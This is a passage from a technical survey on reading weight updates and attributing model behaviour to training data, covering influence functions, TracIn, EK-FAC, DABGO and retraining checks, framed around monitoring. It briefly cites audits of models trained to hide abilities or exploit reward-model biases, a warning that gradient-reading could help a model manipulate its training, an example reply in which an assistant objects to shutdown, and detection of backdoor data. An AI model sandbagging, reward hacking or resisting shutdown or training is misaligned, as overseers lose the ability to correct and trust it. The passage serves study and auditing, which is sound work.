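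For two models trained to hide their abilities, the adapter described some form of this behaviour in 33.0% of its responses. It also falsely reported such behaviour in 15.8% of its responses about models without it. Another model had learned to exploit a reward model's biases. The adapter reported 16 of that model's 52 known behaviours, including one that training had not directly instilled, but it never reported the aim behind them.

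Both methods run the altered model, so the adapter may rely more on activations than on weights. Goel and colleagues leave this question open. *LoRAcles* instead trains a separate model that takes LoRA weights as input and answers questions about them, and reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. In *LoRAcle*, a released version based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, software compresses the weight change into vectors and adds them to the separate model's activations, without running the altered model.

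*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) shows most clearly how hard the general task is. The researchers use a copy of Qwen3-14B as the reader. They add an update to its weights, ask a question that contains no hint of the update's content, and train the reader to describe what the update taught. In some training rounds they add random noise or no update at all, and they train the reader to report that there is nothing to describe. They note that earlier systems readily made up descriptions for such empty updates.

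At least one of 100 attempted descriptions of a new update was correct for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. A reviewer who didn't know the answer would also have to pick the correct description out of the 100. The updates still carried some usable information, since the correct description was more probable with the matching update than with another of the same type.

All these systems read the result of many training steps. Chen and colleagues took 64 steps for each fact or behaviour. The update that a single input would produce is much smaller and noisier, so these scores probably overstate how well the systems would read it.

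### A proposal to have models describe gradients

In *What does a gradient feel like?*, David Africa (2026) proposes an experiment on the gradient itself. The gradient for the weights is far too large to feed into a model, so the experiment would use the derivative of the loss with respect to one layer's activations, which has the same length as an activation.

To get training labels, the experimenter would add this vector to the activations, run the model forward and see which answers became more or less likely. If the probability of "Paris" rose and that of "London" fell, a stronger model might label the vector "Geographical correction from UK to France". The experimenter would then train a small network to insert such vectors while the model processed a prompt, and the model would learn to describe them.

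The main test would check whether the model is reading the gradient rather than the prompt. The experimenter would take a gradient from a mistake about history and insert it while the model read a biology question. To pass, the model would have to report that the gradient pushes it to correct a historical date, and ignore the biology. Africa suggests that such a model might detect harmful training before it changed the weights, but warns that the ability could also help a model resist or manipulate its training.

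This is a plan, and no results appear to have been published as of early December 2026. A pass would show that the description came from the inserted vector, but not that the model recognised the vector as a training signal. As the Messi example shows, an error signal often contains the target token in a form that the output matrix can decode, so the model might just name that token. A useful control would insert an ordinary vector for the same date, made without a gradient. Africa concedes that the method may differ only slightly from inserting ordinary vectors.

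The vector is also only the error-signal half of an update, so it would not show which other inputs the change would affect.

Work on activations may provide some of the tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a system trained to describe single activations in words and tests it on the difference between a model's activations and those of its fine-tuned version. One could apply this to a possible update by making the update on a copy of the model and describing how the activations change.

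### Checking a description by taking the step

A readable description of an update is a hypothesis about what training would do. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that even for activations, the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses or eventually outputs. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network. Updates are harder still to interpret because the same step changes those later layers too. It also changes the attention layers, which *Backward Lens* leaves out, and Adam would rescale the whole step.

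Rosser added five atoms to the weights or subtracted them, at five strengths, and measured the behaviour on 100 questions. The results below are the largest changes at any strength.

| Atom | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
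| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Using the most coherent atom to increase its behaviour had only a modest effect, while one of the least coherent atoms nearly tripled the use of bullet points. The increases are more convincing than the decreases, because a large enough change to the weights can damage a model's output overall. Rosser saw this with the yes/no atom, which made the model incoherent at high strengths.

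The same kind of check works for a single input. The reviewer takes the training step on a copy of the model, using the real optimiser and all the parameters that training would change, and compares the two models' answers to the original prompt, to paraphrases and to unrelated prompts. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for can use the method in *Diff Mining* (2026), which runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary text, records which tokens' scores differ most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear among the largest differences. After a single small step, many of those differences may be too small to distinguish from rounding error, so the comparison needs high-precision arithmetic or a larger step, though a larger step can change the result.

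## Estimating how learning one example would change behaviour elsewhere

Taking a training step on a copy of the model shows only the effect of that step. Someone reviewing training data usually wants to know how including a particular example would change the model's behaviour at the end of training. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would answer that, but it would take too much compute to be practical. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients and from how sharply the loss curves around the trained model's parameters.

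Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) introduced the influence curve, and R. Dennis Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) identified the most influential data points by the effect of deleting them. Early applications were small, and one from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, from a previous maximum of 300 million.

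### Deriving the influence function

Averaging is the simplest case. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training on 100 numbers with an average of 5 gives θ = 5. If we add the number 25 and retrain, θ becomes 525/101, or about 5.198. The influence function predicts 5.2, because it adds a hundredth of the difference between 25 and the old average.

For a general model, let J be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the parameters that minimise it. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the problem to minimising

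J(θ) + ε × loss on z

At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. The gradient of J alone was zero at θ*, and after a small shift Δ it is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian of J. If g is the gradient of the loss on z, then

HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −ε × H⁻¹g

The derivation drops terms in ε², including the small change in g itself. A behaviour f whose gradient is b then changes by b · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

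influence = −b · H⁻¹g

Adding one copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N. In the averaging case, H is 1, g is 5 − 25 = −20 and b is 1, so the influence is 20 and the predicted change from adding the example is 20/100 = 0.2. The behaviour can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the loss on a test question, the log-probability of a reply, or the strength of a concept in the model's activations.

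Sign conventions differ between papers. With the formula above, a positive score means that more weight on the example raises f, which indicates worse performance if f is a loss. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a reply as f, so a positive score means the example makes the reply more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss but drops the minus sign, so its scores describe the effect of removing the example.

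Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, so that it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. It also assumes that training has reached that minimum and that the change in weight is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. The order of the data, the optimiser and the random seed don't appear in the formula because, with a single minimum, they wouldn't affect where training ends.

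### Why curvature matters

With one parameter, curvature only rescales the estimated effect, but with two it can determine whether there is any effect. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1, the behaviour is measured by a loss with gradient (1, 1), and the example has gradient (1, −1). The dot product of the two gradients is zero, so comparing them directly shows no connection.

Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse Hessian divides it by the curvature in each direction, which gives (0.5, −10). The dot product with (1, 1) is −9.5, so the influence is +9.5 and the example would raise the loss. Adding one extra copy of the example to a training set of 1,000 would raise the loss by about 0.0095.

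The two parameters contribute so differently because of the other training examples. Their losses rise steeply when the first parameter moves, so one example can shift it only slightly. The second parameter barely affects those losses, so one example can move it 20 times as far. Koh and Liang show the effect with a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 seems to help with a test image of a 7. With the Hessian, many of the harmful training images are 7s.

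Dividing by a small curvature also magnifies any error in measuring it. If the true curvature of the second parameter were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the influence would be 19.5. Damping limits this problem by adding a constant to the curvature in every direction.

| Damping | From the first parameter | From the second parameter | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | +10.00 | +9.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.48 | +5.00 | +4.52 |
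| 1 | −0.33 | +0.91 | +0.58 |
| 10 | −0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values. A small amount mostly reduces the contribution of flat directions. A very large amount makes all directions count equally, so the ranking of examples approaches the one from plain dot products. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of its average curvature. That rule would give 0.105 here, so an ordinary setting cuts this score by more than half.

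### What the score means when the assumptions fail

Training usually stops well before a minimum, and the loss of a deep network is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. Negative curvature in a direction would reverse the sign of that direction's contribution to the estimate. Koh and Liang approximate the loss as a bowl around the point where training stopped, using damping to remove negative curvature. They show that stopping early shifts the estimate by the same amount for every example, since further training would have moved the parameters anyway. Comparisons between examples therefore still make sense if a minimum is nearby.

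Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature and is what the Hessian would be if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. The score then estimates the result of training the finished model a little further on the example, with penalties for changing its parameters or its outputs on the rest of the data. This is called the proximal Bregman response function.

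Monitoring is about the existing model, so this local question may suit it better than one about a hypothetical retrained model. But a local estimate cannot predict large reorganisations of the model. For example, Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss the formation of complex circuits.

### From one step to a whole training run

How long training continues also affects the answer. Suppose training resumes from the minimum in the two-parameter example, using plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, and z gets its extra weight at every step. Each step adds a new push from z. It also shrinks the deviation that has already built up, multiplying it by 0.8 for the first parameter and 0.99 for the second. If gradients and curvature stay constant, the shift in a parameter after T steps is proportional to

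(1 − (1 − step size × curvature)ᵀ) / curvature

| Steps | From the first parameter | From the second parameter | Effect on the loss, per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.45 | +0.96 | +0.51 |
| 100 | −0.50 | +6.34 | +5.84 |
| 1,000 | −0.50 | +10.00 | +9.50 |

The plain dot product is the right estimate for a single training step, and the version with the inverse Hessian is right once training has converged. A short fine-tuning run can fall anywhere between these two cases.

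TracIn (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*) adds up the effects of single training steps. Each time training uses example z, the loss on a test example falls by about the step size times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The score is the sum of these reductions over the run, so a positive score here means that z lowers the test loss. Garima and colleagues call such examples proponents, and call those that raise the loss opponents. In practice, they compute the dot products only at saved checkpoints, which can reduce accuracy (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

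TracIn doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't require inverting a matrix. It can also score an example that was never in the training data, as if training had used it at each checkpoint. But it does not account for the effect of later training steps, which undo changes along steep directions and leave changes along flat ones. In the two-parameter example, TracIn would give zero however long training lasted.

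TracIn also measures something different from the effect of retraining without an example. If the data contain two copies of an example, removing one changes little, but TracIn assigns influence to both. The scores also depend on which checkpoint is used. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. A monitor that has only the finished model must therefore use a rather uninformative checkpoint.

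Other methods track how each change develops over the rest of the run. They multiply an example's gradient by a factor (I − step size × Hessian) for every later step, which is the matrix form of the shrinking in the table. SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), accounts for the step-size schedule and when the example appeared. It gives less influence to flat directions than the inverse Hessian does, as in the 100-step row. To reduce computation, it divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as statistically stable and independent within each, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, so it misses changes within a segment.

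*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by differentiating through every step of the actual training run, including the optimiser. This gives the exact derivative of one behaviour with respect to the weight of every training example. With the seed and data order fixed, its predictions of the effect of dropping random 1% subsets of a Gemma-2B fine-tuning set had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining.

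An exact estimate requires the ability to replay the training run, and each new behaviour needs another calculation through the whole run. The training process must also be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth and need modifying first.

Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, removing an example also changes the optimiser's running averages, which alters the size of later steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW. In one fine-tuning experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this version raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.33 to 0.67. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the length of the run.

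### Approximating curvature in a large model

For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, which makes it impractical to store, let alone invert. Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the behaviour's gradient first reduces the work, because each training example then needs only one dot product with the resulting vector, which is (0.5, 10) in the two-parameter example. Koh and Liang compute this vector by repeated approximation, without writing out the matrix. For a large model this can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for every new behaviour. Another way to avoid the matrix is to sample slightly different parameters and see which losses rise and fall together.

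For a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the average product of every pair of gradient entries, with targets sampled from the model's own predictions. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates this matrix by assuming that different layers are independent. A linear layer's gradient is an error signal times an activation, and K-FAC also assumes that these two are independent. It can then replace the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones, one containing the average products of activations and the other the average products of error signals. Together they have about 34 million entries, and they can be inverted separately.

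The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight, and half of the tokens have activation 1 and error 3 while the other half have activation 3 and error 1. The gradient is always 3, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 5, by the average squared error, also 5, and gets 25, so it would underestimate the influence by almost a factor of three.

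EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, so in this case it would get 9. Across several behaviours, Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as the iterative approach and far faster. It still ignores interactions between layers, and their version covers only the feed-forward blocks, not attention. Treating layers separately does make it easy to split the score into contributions from each layer and token. The eigenvalue correction needs another pass over the data, and Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it in GPT-2-type models.

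TrackStar makes cruder approximations to search a full pretraining set. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of text. TrackStar divides each gradient entry by its typical size, which the optimiser already tracks, and projects the result to 65,536 numbers. It then multiplies this vector by the inverse square root of a curvature estimate and scales it to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, so the two inverse square roots multiply to give the full inverse.

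If the curvature estimate were exact, the vectors in the two-parameter example would be (0.71, 3.16) and (0.71, −3.16) before the final scaling. Their dot product is −9.5 and their cosine is −0.90. TrackStar's formula has no minus sign, so the negative score also means that learning the example would raise the loss. The final scaling discards the size of the effect, so the score can rank examples but cannot predict how much the loss would change.

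Chang and colleagues also had to include the test questions' gradients in the curvature estimate, with a weight of 90% or more. Otherwise, many of the top results merely resembled the questions' template.

### What influence scores found in language models

A passage can strongly influence an answer without containing it. Chang and colleagues ran a "tail-patch" test, in which they took a single training step on each passage that a method retrieved and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. TrackStar found the passages with the largest effect, while BM25, a standard keyword search, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only made a type of answer, a common entity or a name more likely. The influential passages and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models and after more training. A reviewer who searches for the source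 of a behaviour may therefore find passages that never mention it.

Grosse and colleagues studied how influence changes with model size in four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one test reply, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, all of the top 20 training sequences shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection to its subject. For the largest model, the top sequence was a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with a departing crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

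An arithmetic question about selling clips gave a similar contrast. A legal text about clips in a lift accident influenced the smallest model's answer, while a worked calculation about numbers of friends influenced the largest model's. English text also had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two prompts in the smallest model, but its influence grew with model size. Learning a given text may therefore affect a wider range of behaviour in a large model than in a small one, which is another reason not to use a small model as a stand-in for a large one.

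Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average. When they counted influence from only the middle third of layers, the most influential sequences tended to share a theme with the reply, while those from the upper and lower thirds tended to share words with it. A monitor that uses only the last few layers to save computation could therefore miss the more abstract connections.

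Text in which "first President of the United States" came before "George Washington" strongly influenced how the model completed a sentence with the same order, but text with the order reversed had almost no influence. An update can therefore teach a model a fact in one direction and hardly change its answer to the reverse question.

Most replies also depended on many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt. For famous quotations, the top-ranked sequences contained the quotation itself, so the method can detect copying, but Grosse and colleagues found no clear copying in ordinary replies. Removing a few top-ranked sequences would probably have little effect on behaviour that depends on so many.

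The evidence for the trend towards abstraction comes mainly from people reading selected examples. Grosse and colleagues excluded sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and they couldn't tell whether such cases were errors or real effects. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Taking real steps on a generated text

The influence formula gives the same number if the example and the behaviour swap places, because the Hessian is symmetric. One can therefore estimate how a training example would affect an output by training on the output and measuring how the loss on the example changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this by taking actual gradient steps on the output.

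DABGO starts with a text that the model has generated. It updates one copy of the model for ten steps to make the text more likely, and another copy for ten steps to make it less likely. Each step divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that parameter's curvature, ignoring interactions between parameters. DABGO then measures the loss on each training text under both updated models and ranks the texts by the absolute difference. This requires only forward passes over the training data, without computing a gradient for each training text.

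In the two-parameter example, a small step of size s that lowers the behaviour loss moves the parameters by −s × (0.5, 10), which raises the training example's loss by 9.5s. The opposite step lowers it by the same amount, so the difference is 19s and the method detects the connection that the plain dot product missed. Using both directions also cancels the part of the change that depends on the square of the step. But the absolute value removes the sign that shows the example works against the behaviour, so a text that would suppress an output can rank as high as one that would encourage it.

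Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. In their variant of the tail-patch test, they took one training step on a method's top-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the generated text's probability, regardless of direction. Gecko, in the table, is a search method based on text embeddings.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 5 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 5 | Books, top 20 |
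|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.2 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 177.7 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 258.6 | 470.7 |

DABGO had the largest effect in most cases, though keyword search did better with a single Wikipedia passage, and Gecko did better with some of the smaller sets of book passages. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the full method produced a change of 101%, compared with 83% using only the steps that made the text less likely and 23% using only the steps that made it more likely.

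The test favours DABGO, however. For small steps, training on a passage and measuring the output is nearly the same calculation as training on the output and measuring the passage, and both scores ignore the direction of the change. The comparison also used TrackStar without its adjustment for test questions. In the books experiment, even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%, so the smaller differences in that experiment mean little. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained without the top passages, which gives more independent support. The loss rose most when they removed DABGO's choices, but they tried this on only a handful of generated texts.

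Each generated text requires two passes over the whole training corpus, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest models. A monitor could avoid most of that computation by taking the steps on a new input and measuring the losses on a few hundred texts that represent behaviours of interest. It would need to keep the sign of each change in loss to show whether learning from the input would make a behaviour more or less likely.

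## Checking influence scores against retraining

An influence score predicts how a model's behaviour would change if the model were retrained with particular examples added or removed. Researchers test these predictions by removing or adding the examples that a method ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The simplest version of this test, leave-one-out retraining, removes a single example. Influence scores do well on this test for logistic regression but often fail it for neural networks.

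### Why the formula and retraining disagree

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the influence formula measures something different from leave-one-out retraining, because neural networks don't meet its assumptions that the loss has a single minimum and that training has converged. They split the gap between the formula's results and those of retraining into five parts.

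| Part of the gap | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Starts from untrained weights | Starts from the finished model |
| Proximity | Lets the parameters move anywhere | Penalises movement, through damping |
| Non-convergence | Also fits the remaining data better | Keeps predictions on the remaining data in place |
| Linearisation | Includes the full effect | Uses a straight-line approximation |
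| Solver | Needs no curvature matrix | Inverts the curvature matrix approximately |

Only the last two parts are errors in the calculation. To measure all five, Bae and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, then repeated the training 20 times per task, leaving out a different random example each time. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in every neural network. In a small language model, non-convergence contributed the most.

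On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence scores and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 across five networks. With only 20 deletions, chance produces correlations of about ±0.2, so these results are indistinguishable from zero. The scores' correlation with the proximal Bregman response, which describes training the finished model slightly further with penalties for other changes, ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this local effect, which they consider good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

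The local answer is less useful for deciding whether to delete an example and train again. Methods that follow the training run should come closer to predicting the result of doing so. Deng and colleagues tested these methods against a narrower form of retraining, which leaves an example out of one training step and replays everything else unchanged. They attributed the errors to mismatches between the formula and the training set-up, approximations in the algorithm, and hardware effects such as rounding, which were small. The largest mismatch came from assuming plain gradient descent when the model had been trained with AdamW. After they corrected this, most of the remaining error came from treating the effect on later steps as linear.

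| Training run | Learning rate | Rank correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Rank correlation, modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The Llama correlation of 0.67 was measured at the lowest of three learning rates. At a rate 12 times higher, even the corrected method reached only 0.28. On handwritten digits, the corrected method ranked the examples within each of the last few training steps almost perfectly.

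Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. It adds up the approximate size of the neglected terms over the training run. In two small digit classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could show which scores to distrust. They did not validate it on a language model.

### Noise between runs and effects of groups

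Two training runs on the same data give different models if their random seeds differ, since the seed can set the initial weights, the order of the data and the dropout masks. If removing an example changes the model's behaviour less than changing the seed does, we can learn almost nothing about that example's influence from a single retrained model.

Researchers therefore often change a large part of the data at once. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they train models on many random subsets, each typically containing half the data. They add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict the behaviour of the model trained on it, then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour.

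Seed noise lowers this correlation even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the effect with a noise ratio λ, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. For an ordinary correlation with R seeds averaged per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

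The table applies this formula to the median noise ratios they found, and shows what a perfect method would score.

| Model and data | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The image classifier started from new random weights each time, while the two language models always started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference.

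Noise is a far bigger problem when measuring the effect of a single example. The GPT-2 experiment had 4,656 training examples. If their effects were independent and similar in size, the variance between random halves would be about 1,160 times the square of one example's effect. The variance between seeds would then be about 450 times that square, so detecting one example's effect would take thousands of runs.

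Even with halves, the test takes a lot of compute. Vary and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 runs. They also found two ways to reduce the number of runs. The first uses two seeds per subset to estimate the seed variance and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. The second corrects for the bias in rank correlations when there are few subsets. In the image experiment, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

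In the GPT-2 test, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464. They therefore help predict the results of retraining, but leave much of the variation unexplained.

Removing more data makes the effect easier to see but makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. For example, if a model learns the average of 100 numbers, of which 20 are 25 and the rest are 0, it learns 5. The influence function predicts that removing one 25 lowers the average by 0.2, and the true drop is 0.202. If all 20 are removed, it predicts a drop of 4, but the true drop is 5. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply in a digit classifier as they removed more of the data.

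Redundant examples cause a different problem. Suppose ten documents state a fact and the model can learn it from any one of them. Removing one document changes nothing, so accurate leave-one-out scores would all be zero, and so would their sum, even though removing all ten would erase the fact. Someone who deletes only the top few documents might wrongly conclude that those documents had no influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy and distractors as causes of poor results in tracing facts.

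### Whether high scores find relevant examples

A check that takes less compute than retraining is to label the examples that should matter and see whether the influence scores rank them first. This can mislead if the labels are wrong, since an unlabelled example may have a real effect.

Influence scores did poorly in an early check of this kind on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For each harmful reply, they checked whether a harmful training example ranked first. With 20 harmless examples, three gradient-based methods succeeded at least 92.5% of the time on Llama-2. With 230, their success rates fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from choosing at random. Comparing the model's activations succeeded 97.7% of the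 time. The gradient methods were also worse than comparing activations at finding backdoor examples with the right trigger, particularly when the data contained several triggers.

The labels in the harmful-data test were sound, since attacks on Llama-2 succeeded only 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, compared with about 90% when the data included the harmful examples. The influence scores' success rate was far below chance, which suggests that a few harmless examples ranked first for nearly every query. The formulas did not normalise the gradients, so examples with large gradients may have dominated the rankings.

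Li and colleagues give three explanations. First, damping can outweigh the curvature estimate, leaving little more than a plain dot product. Second, it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. Third, changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far but had very different effects on safety. This last argument is weaker, since an influence score depends on the direction in which the parameters move as well as how far.

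To check influence scores against retraining, Sindlinger and colleagues split a corpus into texts with a chosen property and texts without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the texts without the property. If only the first model learned the relevant behaviour, the removed texts must have contributed to it. The researchers then checked whether influence scores for that behaviour identified those texts.

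The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and tested four grammatical patterns. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, removing sentences with a given pattern from the training data reduced accuracy on that pattern to chance or below for three of the four. At 5.6 billion tokens, for example, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. The exception was "there are" followed by a quantity, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or because the pattern is easy to learn.

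Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many sentences that mentioned only one of them, if that entity was fairly rare. Among facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia. Some answers improved because a competing answer was gone. Without "Warsaw", for example, the model could correctly choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. Only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia met the requirement that the model trained on the full data knew them and the model trained on the filtered data didn't.

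The comparison covered three influence methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. It also included BM25, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. BM25 doesn't use the model, so an influence method that doesn't outperform it may only be matching words.

Each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence scores for the two sentences in the pair. The table shows how many of the top ten training sentences had the target property, for the best influence method and the largest models.

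| Property | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | Much better, at 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

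The results for facts make BM25 look worse than it is. When the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels out, so BM25 matches any sentence about France. It improved substantially when it ranked texts by the correct sentence alone. But the influence methods needed the contrasting sentence to find reflexives and words such as "anymore". A monitor rarely has such a pair, so the table may overstate how well the influence methods would work in practice.

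Many high-ranking sentences without the target property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Scaling gradients to the same length gives a name in a very short text a lot of weight, so 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Unscaled dot products also favoured short answers in the data-selection work by Xia and colleagues, so a retraining test should control for text length whether or not the gradients are scaled.

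Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for each model and didn't retrain without the highest-ranked sentences. Their results show which known causes the scores recover, but not whether the other high-ranking sentences affected the model.

Agreement between methods can't settle that either. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven base models fine-tuned for each of five tasks. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients or text embeddings. When they used different kinds, only pairs of keyword and embedding methods exceeded 65%. The test also fits a separate weight for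 each query, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings could count as agreeing.

When Schoenegger and Roth inspected individual cases, BM25 often matched examples by repeated instructions and persona prompts rather than by task. Gradient and embedding methods more often matched them by structure or type of reply. Agreement from a second gradient method therefore adds little independent confirmation, and disagreement between a gradient method and BM25 doesn't show which is right.

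### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

Retraining can show whether sentences with high influence scores affect a model even when they lack the target property. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they used filters to set aside sentences that contained it, then ranked the rest by influence with EK-FAC. They removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

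They compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They repeated the comparison for five initialisations, each time giving the models being compared the same initial weights and data order. They used separate test sentences to calculate influence and to measure accuracy.

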